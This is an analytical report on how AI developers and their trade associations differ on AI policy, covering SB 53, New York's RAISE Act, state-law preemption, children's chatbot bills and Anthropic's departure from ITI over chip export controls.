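Toenshoff expects similar reactions on other issues that consumers care about, such as labour rights and data protection. AI could be another. In the AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, Amba Kak, who helps lead the institute and formerly advised the Federal Trade Commission, says public scepticism has made it untenable for technology chief executives to oppose all regulation. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it has an interest in promoting this view. But if Kak is right, developers have a reason to leave their least popular positions to associations.

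AI developers have not always left public opposition to trade associations. In 2024, Google and OpenAI openly opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill for the most capable models, and Meta registered "concerns", according to *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025). Trade groups also opposed the bill, so the companies could have stayed silent. Perhaps they thought the bill mattered enough to risk some bad publicity, or doubted that many customers would notice.

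Meta's approach to the RAISE Act, a New York AI safety bill, looks closer to the theory. Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) describes Meta as opposing the bill through Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance, both of which it co-founded, and CCIA, of which it is a member. The groups' opposition and their ties to Meta don't show that Meta asked them to oppose the bill.

Customers may matter less in AI than in air travel. Consumers should have power over chatbot companies because they can switch in minutes if they dislike a company's lobbying, but they have less influence over a developer that, like SAP, sells mostly to other businesses. A company choosing a model for customer service will probably care most about price, reliability and security. It may even welcome lobbying against a rule that would raise its own costs.

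Employees' opinions may matter more than consumers' to AI developers, which compete for a limited number of skilled researchers, some of whom have strong views on AI policy. The finding by Minefee and colleagues on liberal-leaning employees gives this some indirect support, though they measured share prices, not resignations. Toenshoff includes workers in the theory but tested only consumers. An association would also protect a company's reputation less among its own staff, who are more likely than customers to learn what the company asked the association to do.

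Fewer companies also share the blame. When BSA asked the Senate in July 2026 for a high threshold for rules on frontier models, most of its 44 members had no such model, so an outsider would naturally suspect the few that did of being behind the request. Developers also sometimes split from their associations, as Anthropic did when it left ITI over chip exports, which set it apart from the members that stayed. If AI customers behave like the people in Toenshoff's experiment, and care about export controls at all, the companies that stayed have lost much of their protection.

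### Deniability or honest disagreement?

Deniability is a company's ability to disown a position taken by a group it funds. Google's *Transparency* page, updated in February 2026, disowns such positions in advance by saying that supporting an outside organisation does not mean endorsing its "entire agenda". Mother Jones' *Google Has Made Some Generous Contributions to Climate Change Deniers* (2019) reported that the company used the same words that year when asked about its contributions to groups that had campaigned against climate legislation.

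Investors do not always separate a company from the associations it supports. In Public Citizen's *Google's Lack of Political Spending Transparency Threatens Brand, Hurts Democracy*, a shareholder advocate at the fund manager Green Century Capital Management said people saw Google's support for the US Chamber of Commerce as an implicit endorsement of policies that Google claimed to oppose. Green Century had organised 16 investor groups to write to Google about it.

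A company that says it disagrees with its association's lobbying may be telling the truth. The Good Lobby, which campaigns on corporate political responsibility, argues that associations often "go rogue" and lobby against what many of their members want. Outsiders couldn't distinguish a company in that position from one that quietly asked for the lobbying, because both would have a position gap, a difference between what the company says and what its association says.

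The most useful evidence would come from inside the company or the association, such as emails, committee minutes or votes, but it rarely becomes public. In 2021, reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, posed as recruiters and recorded Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist. According to Channel 4 News' *Revealed* (2021), McCoy said the company preferred its associations to answer hostile questions at congressional hearings and be "the whipping boy". ExxonMobil told Unearthed that the comments did not reflect how it expects its people to engage, and that McCoy had no part in developing its policy positions (*Inside Exxon's playbook*). McCoy may also have exaggerated to impress a recruiter, but few lobbyists have described the purpose of the arrangement so plainly.

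A company's other actions on the same bill can also affect how well an association protects its reputation. In 2025, Google took no public position on California's AB 566, which would require web browsers to let users automatically tell websites not to share their data. But The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025) found that Google had emailed small businesses asking them to sign a petition against the bill. The petition came from the Connected Commerce Council, which Google helps fund, and did not carry Google's name. The bill's author, Josh Lowenthal, learned of the emails only when a reporter asked him about them.

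Google also reported paying the California Chamber of Commerce, which led the opposition, almost $100,000 for lobbying that year, and TechNet $2,500. The payments alone are weak evidence, because both groups lobby on many bills. The emails are much stronger evidence, because they show that Google itself was working for the same result. Google's silence was strategic, and there is no sign that it disagreed with the groups it paid.

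A company that honestly disagrees with its association should leave different evidence. It might tell legislators before the vote that the association does not speak for it, argue against the position inside the association, or cut its dues and leave. Each of these steps requires the company to give up something, if only goodwill, while a general disclaimer on a website requires almost no sacrifice.

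Toenshoff found that associations usually take less popular positions than their member companies, and that the gap is largest for companies that sell to the public. Ordinary disagreement alone would sometimes put associations on the more popular side, as happened with the coal company Peabody, which scored 19 on climate lobbying while its associations scored 34. The overall pattern supports deniability as part of the explanation, but it does not show why any particular company and its associations differ.

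Even when a company publicly opposes its association's position, it may be giving up less than it seems to. ExxonMobil has supported a carbon tax for years. McCoy told the undercover reporters that the tax would never happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil insists that its support is genuine. A company's support for a policy is stronger evidence of what it wants when the policy has a real chance of becoming law.

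## Where have AI developers and their associations taken different positions?

Disagreement between a company and its association is easiest to see when both write to the same legislature about the same bill, but this is uncommon. More often, the company takes no public position or the two comment on different bills, so outsiders have to infer how far they disagree.

AI developers and their associations are known to have differed in three ways. Sometimes a company supports a policy that its association opposes. Sometimes a company chooses to take no public position while its association lobbies. In other cases, both have reservations about regulation, but the association resists it more strongly. Companies and associations also often agree, so looking only at disputes would make differences seem more common than they are.

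### Open contradiction over SB 53

In September 2025, California's legislature was preparing its final votes on SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's safety bill for frontier models. It was a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models would have to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks if their annual revenue was above $500 million. The bill defined these as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It set no standard for how low the risks had to be.

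Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September as "a solid path" towards thoughtful regulation. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Three days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless amended, meaning they would drop their opposition if Wiener made the changes they wanted. It listed Chamber of Progress as opposed outright but did not quote its reasons.

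TechNet is the only one of these groups that Anthropic is known to have joined, so only TechNet's stance counts as a difference between Anthropic and its own association. TechNet had announced Anthropic as a member before October 2024, so Anthropic was probably still a member in September 2025, but this is not certain.

TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber explained their objections in a joint letter, which the committee quoted at length. Several of the objections concerned provisions that Anthropic had praised.

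| Provision of SB 53 | Anthropic | TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier duties for large developers | Supported, with exemptions for smaller companies | Wanted duties to depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size |
| Reports of serious incidents within 15 days | Supported | Wanted more flexibility, because an investigation may take longer |
| Confidential summaries of risks from models used internally | Supported | Called a three-month schedule unnecessary and feared leaks |
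| Protection for whistleblowers | Supported | Preferred existing law |
| Fines of up to $1 million | Supported monetary penalties | Called the sum excessive for paperwork errors and wanted 60 days to correct them |

Anthropic and the associations disagreed most directly about company size. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition or "even just be accused" of it. The associations replied, in effect, that a small company could build an equally dangerous model, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They also quoted the governor's expert working group, which had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

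The associations overstated the exemption, since smaller developers of frontier models would still have had to report serious incidents and publish a short transparency report. The complaint was also odd coming from TechNet, whose members include startups that the exemption would protect. TechNet may have been reflecting its larger members' wish for rules that also bind their competitors, or it may have picked an argument that the governor's advisers had already endorsed.

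Anthropic and the associations were closer than their formal positions suggest. By early September, Wiener had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Anthropic endorsed this narrower version, and the associations thanked Wiener for the changes. But Anthropic wanted future rules to go further, with more detail about developers' safety tests and regulators who could update the rules. The amendments, by contrast, had removed the attorney general's power to update the bill's definitions.

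BSA had opposed an earlier version of the bill outright in a letter of 21 August. In a footnote, it listed OpenAI and Microsoft among its members. BSA argued that the bill regulated the largest models regardless of what people used them for, and that AI auditing was too immature for a legal requirement. It also warned that detailed safety protocols, once public, could become "a roadmap for bad actors to exploit". BSA pointed out that this version would require a company to report an employee's accidental access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, even if the employee changed nothing.

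Wiener's amendments dealt with the audits and the accidental access, but the committee still listed BSA as opposed on 11 September. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

Anthropic is the only frontier developer on the committee's list, for or against. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon are absent. The list covers only registered positions, so these developers may have expressed views privately or elsewhere. Still, BSA formally opposed a bill on which OpenAI and Microsoft had not registered a position.

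Anthropic told the legislature that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind already had safety practices similar to those in the bill. If so, BSA was warning about publishing documents that two of its members already published in some form. The warning may still be consistent with those members' practices, since a company that publishes voluntarily can choose how much to reveal and can stop.

### Silence on blocking state laws

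In 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's tax bill. On 25 June, Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that companies had "largely deferred to trade associations" in lobbying for the ban. It named the US Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, a trade group for internet and communications companies. The Chamber said the ban would stop "confusing" state and local regulation. On 30 June, TechNet's president issued a statement about a compromise between Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn (TechNet, 2025).

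Companies had good reason to leave this to associations. Officials in all 50 states and dozens of advocacy groups had criticised the ban, and at least four Republican senators had doubts about it. Toenshoff's theory predicts that companies will stay quiet in these conditions, at least if they fear the public's reaction.

Some industry figures did take public positions. Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, said the country must avoid "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". Bloomberg Government described the ban as a top priority for Meta but quoted nobody from the company. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, shared posts supporting the ban.

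By August, after the first attempt to block state rules had failed, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress directly to block them, Bloomberg Government reported. The companies therefore probably did not stay in the background in June because they disagreed with the associations. They seem to have wanted much the same thing and to have let the associations lobby for it at first.

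Anthropic took a different view when it endorsed SB 53. It said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI's progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". This position is hard to reconcile with a ban on state laws before any federal law exists to replace them.

It is harder to interpret the Senate Commerce Committee's list of supporters for Senator Cruz's AI framework and the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. The list names Microsoft and Meta individually. It does not name OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but it includes TechNet, to which all three have belonged, along with ITI and NetChoice.

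Companies could join the list in their own names, as Dell, Arm, Moveworks and Andreessen Horowitz did. But a company missing from the list may have disagreed, preferred to leave the matter to its associations or never been asked. The list is undated, so it is difficult to confirm who belonged to which group at the time. It also covers both the framework and the bill, so a supporter may have cared about only one of them.

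Microsoft's entry shows that a company can be more forward than its association. Microsoft belongs to BSA, which is not on the list.

### The letter against New York's RAISE Act

On 12 May 2025, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, BSA, CCIA, the think tank R Street and others sent New York's legislative leaders a letter opposing the RAISE Act. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) reported that their main objection was to a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime", meaning legal duties on developers to prevent harm before releasing a model.

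According to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025), NetChoice and another industry group, the American Innovators Network, lobbied against a New York AI bill, but the legislature passed it in June. In November, technology groups were pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it.

The signers that Bloomberg Law named were all organisations, but the bill targeted companies such as OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI joined BSA in July 2024 and was still on the August 2025 membership list, so it was a member when BSA signed. Meta probably belonged to NetChoice and CCIA at the time, because later records list it as a member of both.

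There is much less evidence of what these members said themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign organisation, says Meta opposed the bill through groups it funds, but this is the institute's interpretation, not a statement by Meta. The letter therefore only suggests strategic silence. The evidence is weaker than for the ban on state laws, where reporters following the lobbying said companies had deferred to their associations.

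A company could support California's SB 53 and object in good faith to New York's RAISE Act, so its view of one bill does not establish its view of the other. The California committee compared the two bills and found New York's much harsher. The RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones, while SB 53 limited fines to $1 million. The New York bill also gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

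### Differences of strength over chatbots for children

Companies and associations sometimes differ in how strongly they object, without taking opposite sides. In an early example, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs", Pluribus News reported. This was well short of an endorsement but much milder than the trade groups' opposition.

California's bills on chatbots for children look like another example, but the evidence is less direct. The first, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots, which simulate a lasting humanlike relationship. On 18 August 2025, CCIA (2025) led a coalition in writing to a Senate committee to oppose the bill. A month later, CCIA (2025), acting for itself and four other groups including TechNet and the California Chamber, asked Newsom to veto it.

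The groups welcomed some amendments but still considered the bill far too broad. To count as a companion, a chatbot had to remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The groups argued that almost any general chatbot could meet all three conditions. They also said the bill would violate older teenagers' right to receive information, lead to intrusive age checks and encourage speculative lawsuits.

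The complaint about definitions was reasonable, at least for the first and third conditions, but the economic argument was much weaker. The groups warned that California could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue. They took forecasts that AI would add between 1% and 15% to GDP, applied those percentages to the state's $266 billion in tax revenue and assumed California would lose the whole amount. For that to happen, a bill about children's companion chatbots would have to stop most practical uses of AI in the state. Their more modest scenario, in which companies moved 2,000 AI jobs elsewhere, would cost about $44 million a year.

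Newsom vetoed the bill. TechNet thanked him, while saying that it shared the bill's goal.

In January 2026, TechNet (2026), CCIA and the California Chamber opposed Senator Steve Padilla's SB 300. The bill would have tightened SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that had taken effect that month. It would have replaced a standard based on reasonable precautions with a requirement that companies prevent their chatbots from producing prohibited sexual material for minors. TechNet objected that one failure could make a company liable however careful it had been, and asked legislators to see how SB 243 worked before changing it.

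OpenAI (2026) took a warmer tone about a later bill, SB 1119 by Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, writing to Newsom on 28 August 2026 that it "strongly supports" the bill. The bill would require companies to determine users' ages, assess risks to young people before releasing a product and undergo independent audits. They would also have to protect young users from harmful content, give parents controls and limit targeted advertising.

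Some of these provisions resemble ones that OpenAI's associations had resisted. The groups that opposed AB 1064 had warned about age verification, and BSA had told California a year earlier that AI audits were premature, though it was discussing catastrophic risks, not child safety. TechNet had announced OpenAI as a member before October 2024, and BSA still listed OpenAI as a member in July 2026.

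But the letters concern different bills. OpenAI also praised SB 1119 for preserving teenagers' access to chatbots and responsible uses of memory, both of which the associations had feared losing under AB 1064. Legislators may have removed much of what the industry disliked, in which case TechNet might have found SB 1119 acceptable too. The three bills therefore suggest, but don't prove, that OpenAI was more willing than its associations to accept regulation.

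OpenAI already had much of what SB 1119 would require. In the same letter, it described parental controls, stronger default protections and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and it had backed its own children's AI safety measure. Anthropic was in a similar position on SB 53. Amodei told KQED that the company was already testing for catastrophic risks and publishing the results. Anthropic also argued that, without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes.

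Both companies therefore had a commercial reason to support rules that would cost their competitors more than themselves. This helps explain why they could support regulation more easily than an association whose other members would have to change their products, though it doesn't make their support insincere.

### Cases of agreement

TechNet and CCIA opposed the version of SB 53 that Anthropic endorsed. Six months later, they supported Anthropic in court against the Pentagon. The brief CCIA published asked for the result Anthropic wanted but did not endorse the company's restrictions on military use.

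In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, TechNet led a brief asking a federal appeals court to reject an order that let copyright holders sue Anthropic as a group. TechNet's general counsel, Drew Hudson, said the order "invites widespread class action abuse" against American AI companies. CCIA and the Consumer Technology Association joined the brief. The committee listed both as opponents of SB 53, though CCIA's opposition depended on whether Wiener amended the bill.

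AI developers and their associations may agree more easily on lawsuits than on safety bills. A ruling against Anthropic could also harm its competitors by making it easier to sue any developer or exclude any contractor. A safety bill burdens each company differently, depending on what it already does.

AI developers and their associations also often agree on preemption. Microsoft and the US Chamber made almost the same argument about conflicting state laws. Chamber of Progress criticised state regulation in August 2025 while Google, one of its members, was lobbying directly against such regulation. Even BSA and Anthropic preferred a single national law, though they disagreed about whether California should act in the meantime.

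The clearest contradictions involve Anthropic, which disagreed with TechNet over SB 53 and with ITI over chip export controls. Axios also reported that Anthropic was the only major company not to sign a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These cases are better evidence about Anthropic than about AI developers in general. OpenAI, Google and Meta seem to have contradicted their associations less often, or at least less publicly.

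### The associations' reply

Associations say they represent their whole membership, not any one company. When Anthropic left ITI, an ITI spokesperson told Axios that the group's letter expressed the "broad consensus position" of its members. TechNet's *Our Story* describes its staff as lobbying "on behalf of our member companies". In its letter on SB 300, TechNet said it had 100 members, in fields from online retail to advanced energy and finance. An association that large could rarely take a position if every member had to agree.

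Associations do not oppose every AI policy. In September 2024, TechNet called for a permanent federal AI Safety Institute (TechNet, 2024). In its veto request on AB 1064, CCIA said the groups had offered amendments and discussed them with people outside the technology industry.

This is a fair defence against the charge that an association misrepresents a member whenever the two disagree. But a claim of "broad consensus" or a count of members doesn't show how many companies asked for a position or how much it mattered to them. SB 53's main duties would have applied only to large developers of frontier models, so most of TechNet's members had little direct stake in the bill. A legislator who wanted to know whether developers could comply would have learned more from the few companies those duties would have covered.

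## Who decides what an association says, and what can a dissenting member do?

An American trade association usually has a board, drawn from its member companies, that hires the president and approves the budget. Below the board, committees of members' lobbyists discuss bills, and the association's staff write the letters and testimony. Dues often rise with a company's revenue, and the highest tier may come with a board seat. A member's influence over a particular letter varies by association, and associations publish little about it.

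### What the groups say about their own rules

TechNet's *Benefits of Membership* calls the group's positions "member-endorsed". Members can attend a monthly federal policy committee that discusses TechNet's work on priority bills, and all members receive a weekly report on what the staff have done. But TechNet's state team, which has eight regional directors, worked on 808 bills in 2025, or about 67 a month, too many for members to have debated each in detail. More likely, members agree on broad principles and the staff decide how those apply to each state bill.

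TechNet also has an Executive Council. In June 2026, TechNet named Mamoon Hamid, a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, as the council's chair and added John Zecca of the stock exchange Nasdaq (TechNet, 2026). Executives from Google and Amazon also sit on the council, alongside members from quite different businesses.

In a September 2025 letter to congressional leaders, ITI (2025) described itself in a footnote as "consensus-driven" and said the letter gave its members' collective opinion, "not the position of any one company". Consensus is weaker than unanimity, and usually means that most members agree and nobody objects strongly enough to stop the rest. ITI does not explain in the footnote how many members must agree, or whether one company can block a letter.

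NetChoice and Chamber of Progress both told Pluribus News that their members have no vote on the groups' positions. This supports the groups' claim to independence. It is also convenient for members, who can truthfully say they did not vote for an unpopular lawsuit.

### Influence without a vote

A member without a vote can still stop paying dues. An association's president who wants to keep a large member will try to guess what would make it leave, and may drop a position before anyone complains. The company gets its way without asking, so there is no record for a reporter or shareholder to find.

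How much a departure matters depends on the member's share of the budget. If all 80 of ITI's members paid the same dues, one departure would cost the group 1.25% of its dues income. A group with 15 equal funders would lose almost 7%. Dues are rarely equal, so losing one of the largest members could cost a group much more.

The lack of a vote may even favour large companies. If each member had one vote, Google would have no more say than a startup. Without votes, staff can listen most to the companies whose money they would miss. A president with strong convictions and many small funders might instead come close to ignoring them all. Kovacevich told Pluribus News that he started Chamber of Progress because he was a "pro-tech Democrat" who wanted to join his party's debate, so he presumably has views that did not come from funders.

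### A worked example

In Toenshoff's theory, an association's position is an average of its members' positions, weighted by how hard each member lobbies the association. This average can be a position that one member rejects.

Suppose an association has three members, and a legislature is considering an AI safety bill. Each possible position has a score from 0 (defeat the bill) to 100 (pass it as written). Company A wants 10, company B wants 40 and company C wants 90. Company A sends senior people to every meeting and drafts much of the text, so its effort counts as 6, compared with 3 for B and 1 for C. The association's position is then:

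(6 × 10 + 3 × 40 + 1 × 90) ÷ (6 + 3 + 1) = 270 ÷ 10 = 27

At 27, the association would oppose the bill unless legislators weakened it considerably. Suppose also that each member can tolerate any position within 35 points of its own. A and B would accept 27, but C is 63 points away and would reject it. The table shows the outcomes under other rules, and if C works harder or leaves.

| Rule or change | Association's position | Members that reject it |
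|---|---|---|
| Members count according to effort | 27 | C |
| Members count equally | 47 | A and C |
| Majority vote | 40 | C |
| Every member must be able to tolerate the position | None | Nobody |
| C raises its effort from 1 to 9 | 55 | A |
| C leaves | 20 | Nobody who remains |

Majority voting gives 40 because B is in the middle. A and B would outvote C on anything higher, and B and C would outvote A on anything lower. A tolerates nothing above 45 and C tolerates nothing below 55, so a strict consensus rule would keep the association silent. If C worked as hard as the other two combined, it could get a position it tolerates, but A would then dissent.

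Dues can have the same effect as effort. If A paid most of the budget, staff who feared losing that money would stay at or below 45 whatever B and C did.

C's departure would move the association only seven points, but away from what C wants. The remaining members could then describe themselves as unanimous. A real company would also have to consider the many other bills on which it agrees with the association.

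### Arguing inside, disclaimers and separate lobbying

A dissenting member risks least by arguing inside the association. It keeps its access, avoids embarrassing anyone, and might win softer wording. But outsiders rarely see the argument, so they usually can't tell a member that objected and lost from one that never objected.

A company can also publish a disclaimer. On its political engagement page, quoted by Pluribus News, Meta says that it joins outside groups to take part in conversations about issues that directly affect it, and that it does not always agree with their positions. Google's disclaimer is similar. Both are too general to show which positions, if any, the company disagrees with. A legislator would learn much more from a statement that named the association and the bill. TechNet's members, at least, would have trouble claiming they knew too little to make one, because they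 receive a weekly report on its lobbying.

A company that lobbies separately has more work to do, but it can tell legislators what it wants. Anthropic has done this on China and AI. In December 2025, its head of national security testified to a Senate subcommittee in the company's name (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). On 10 February 2026, Dario Amodei met Senator Elizabeth Warren. She announced the same day that she and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, planned a bill to ban the sale of certain AI chips to China (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban*). The timing doesn't show that Amodei persuaded her, and a bill with sponsors from both parties was probably under discussion before they met.

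*Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (Axios, 2026), published two days later, reports the company's gift to Public First Action, an advocacy group that Republican and Democratic strategists founded and lead. The group wants export controls on AI chips and more public visibility into AI companies. It also opposes federal preemption of state AI laws without a strong federal standard. Anthropic said it gave the money because "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side.

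Anthropic's gift is also indirect lobbying, because the company responded to groups it disagreed with by funding one that shared its views. It announced the gift, though, so anyone can trace the money.

Dissent is easier with a sign-on letter than within an association, because each company decides for itself whether to sign a letter, while an association signs for all its members. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed it and that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline.

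### Anthropic's departure from ITI

ITI had opposed the Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills, for at least a year before Anthropic left. The bill would require companies to track their AI chips, to make smuggling harder. In its September 2025 letter, ITI argued that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their own products as free of tracking and win customers from American companies. It asked Congress to instead support a study of ways to verify a chip's location. ITI also criticised two other proposals in the letter, one on export licences and one on foreign customers' use of American chips through cloud services.

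By 2026, the Chip Security Act had moved forward along with two other bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress and allow time for review before approving licences to export sensitive chips to adversarial countries. The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bills, reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2 in January and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March.

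A bill with that much support in committee can still fail to reach a vote of the whole House or Senate. Congress passes a defence bill every year, however, so supporters tried to attach all three bills to it. In mid-July, the Senate's version was set to include them in a package of amendments, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website. Asking for better drafting was no longer enough for ITI.

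ITI wrote to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, urging them to remove all three bills. According to Axios, ITI argued in the letter that the bills would hurt American dominance in global markets. The review period in the AI OVERWATCH Act had already been shortened from two years to 18 months, but ITI called even the shorter period "an eternity".

The following week, Axios reported that Anthropic was ending its membership. The company supported all three bills and was leaving because ITI was trying to block them. ITI's spokesperson gave the same reason, adding that the members were "aligned" in believing that the bills would undermine American technology, and that this position had wide support across the rest of the industry and business generally.

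One objection doesn't disprove a "broad consensus", and ITI may well have been right about its other members. Nvidia, an ITI member, sells the chips that the bills would restrict. Anthropic sells AI models and competes with Chinese developers that want those chips, so it had a commercial interest in the controls as well as an argument about national security. Google and OpenAI also belong to ITI, but the statement doesn't show whether they asked for the letter, agreed with it or just didn't object. Yet ITI had still been speaking for Anthropic's whole industry two months earlier, in June, when Flynn (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* that ITI represented 80 companies driving the nation's AI development.

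Anthropic gave up valuable support by leaving. ITI had backed it in court against the Pentagon, and TechNet said the groups behind one joint brief in April together represented hundreds of technology companies. But Anthropic could expect other associations to keep helping. CCIA publicly criticised the appeals court's ruling against the company on 25 September, after Anthropic had left.

Anthropic's position also had support on the political right. American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation asked House leaders to keep the three bills in the final defence bill, Semafor reported. Semafor listed the White House among the bills' opponents, but Axios reported that the White House had given technical assistance with the Senate's package. Axios also reported that when Anthropic left, the full Senate had not yet taken up the defence bill and was due back from its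 summer recess on 14 September.

### Has Anthropic stayed in TechNet?

TechNet is the only other one of the seven main groups that Anthropic is known to have joined. There seems to be no public report that Anthropic has left since TechNet announced its membership, but there is no recent confirmation that it is still a member either. TechNet's support for Anthropic in the Pentagon case doesn't confirm membership, because an association can support a company that doesn't belong to it.

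If Anthropic is still a member of TechNet, it pays dues to a group that opposed SB 53 unless amended. It has also given $20 million to a group that campaigns for more transparency from AI developers. Anthropic does not appear to have explained publicly why it would leave ITI over chips but not TechNet over SB 53.

Anthropic may have treated the two associations differently for several reasons. TechNet's opposition to SB 53 was conditional, and Governor Newsom signed the bill anyway, so Anthropic had little cause to punish TechNet over a fight Anthropic had won. ITI, by contrast, wanted the chip bills removed altogether when Congress might have passed them. TechNet also lobbies in every state, and Anthropic would find that work expensive to replace. Or Anthropic may care more about chips.

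### Does leaving change the association?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the members who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to leave, which removes the people most likely to press for improvement. Company C's departure in the worked example has this effect. But if enough members leave, or threaten to, the organisation may change to keep the rest.

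Apple's departure from the US Chamber of Commerce fits the first pattern better. Apple resigned in October 2009 because the Chamber opposed the Environmental Protection Agency's plans to regulate greenhouse gases. Three energy companies, Pacific Gas and Electric, PNM Resources and Exelon, had announced their departures in the previous weeks. Nike gave up its seat on the Chamber's board but remained a member, saying it could influence climate policy better from inside.

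Neither approach had much visible effect. The Chamber told Apple that it had misunderstood the Chamber's position, and in 2010 it went to court to challenge the agency's finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The Chamber endorsed a market-based approach to cutting emissions in 2021, but business and politics had changed so much by then that Apple can hardly take the credit. Apple did not give up on associations, and it belongs to ITI, according to 9to5Mac's report on ITI's letter, *Industry group representing Apple voices concern to Pentagon over Anthropic ban*.

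Departures from ALEC, the conservative group that produced many model state bills, had more varied results. In 2012, after the killing of the Florida teenager Trayvon Martin, campaigners attacked ALEC for promoting "stand your ground" laws, which widen the right to use deadly force in self-defence. Coca-Cola, Kraft and McDonald's were among the companies that left. That April, ALEC closed the task force that had worked on gun and voter identification laws. Few of its corporate members had much commercial interest in either subject, so ALEC could drop both and continue its work on taxes and regulation.

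In 2014, Microsoft became the first of several technology companies to leave the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) over climate change. That September, Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said on a radio programme that ALEC was "literally lying" about climate change and that Google would not renew its membership. Yahoo soon left too, and Facebook said it was unlikely to renew. ALEC continued its work on energy, which mattered to its remaining members. It also became more protective of its reputation, and in 2015 its lawyers demanded that two campaign groups stop accusing it of denying climate change.

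These cases suggest that departures work best when many companies leave together over something the remaining members don't need. Anthropic left ITI without other companies, over a subject that matters a great deal to ITI's chipmakers, and ITI responded by repeating its position. But legislators learned that at least one major AI developer disagreed with ITI, which ITI's letter did not show, and supporters of the three bills could cite Anthropic.

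Whether ITI lost a moderating voice is less clear. In September 2025, ITI objected to the Chip Security Act "in its current form" and proposed a study instead. A year later, it wanted the bill out of the defence package. Anthropic left after that change, so its departure cannot have caused it. Any objections Anthropic raised inside ITI did not prevent the letter.

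## Who stands behind AI policy coalitions and sign-on letters?

When ITI asked Congress to drop three chip bills, legislators could judge the request against ITI's long record on other bills. A coalition formed for a single campaign has a much shorter record, and a sign-on letter has only the names of its signers.

| | Trade association | Sponsored coalition | Sign-on letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Many members, through annual dues | One company or a few | The organisers, since signing is usually free |
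| Who controls the position | Staff, board and committees | Usually the sponsor, sometimes after bargaining with partners | Whoever drafts it, and the rest sign or decline |
| What a reader can see | The association's name and often a list of members | The coalition's name and its supporters, but not always its sponsor | Every signer |
| What a reader usually can't see | Which members asked for the position | Who recruited the supporters, and what they were told | Who wrote the text, and what the signers say in private |

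Sponsored coalitions vary the most, because the sponsor can decide how prominently to use its name. In one early 2026 campaign, OpenAI's name became steadily less prominent.

### From rival ballot measures to a joint campaign

In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a California bill on companion chatbots, as TechNet and CCIA had asked him to. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates films, apps and games for families, had sponsored the bill. Its *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's own lobbyists had also opposed the bill, the same position its associations took.

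Californians can also pass laws by popular vote. A week after the veto, Common Sense filed a ballot measure that reused much of the bill's language, as MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* reported. In December, OpenAI filed a competing measure. CalMatters (2026) found that it mostly repeated a law Newsom had already signed, including a duty to remind people every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Each measure provided that if voters approved both, the one with more "yes" votes would win, so OpenAI's weaker measure could have cancelled Common Sense's.

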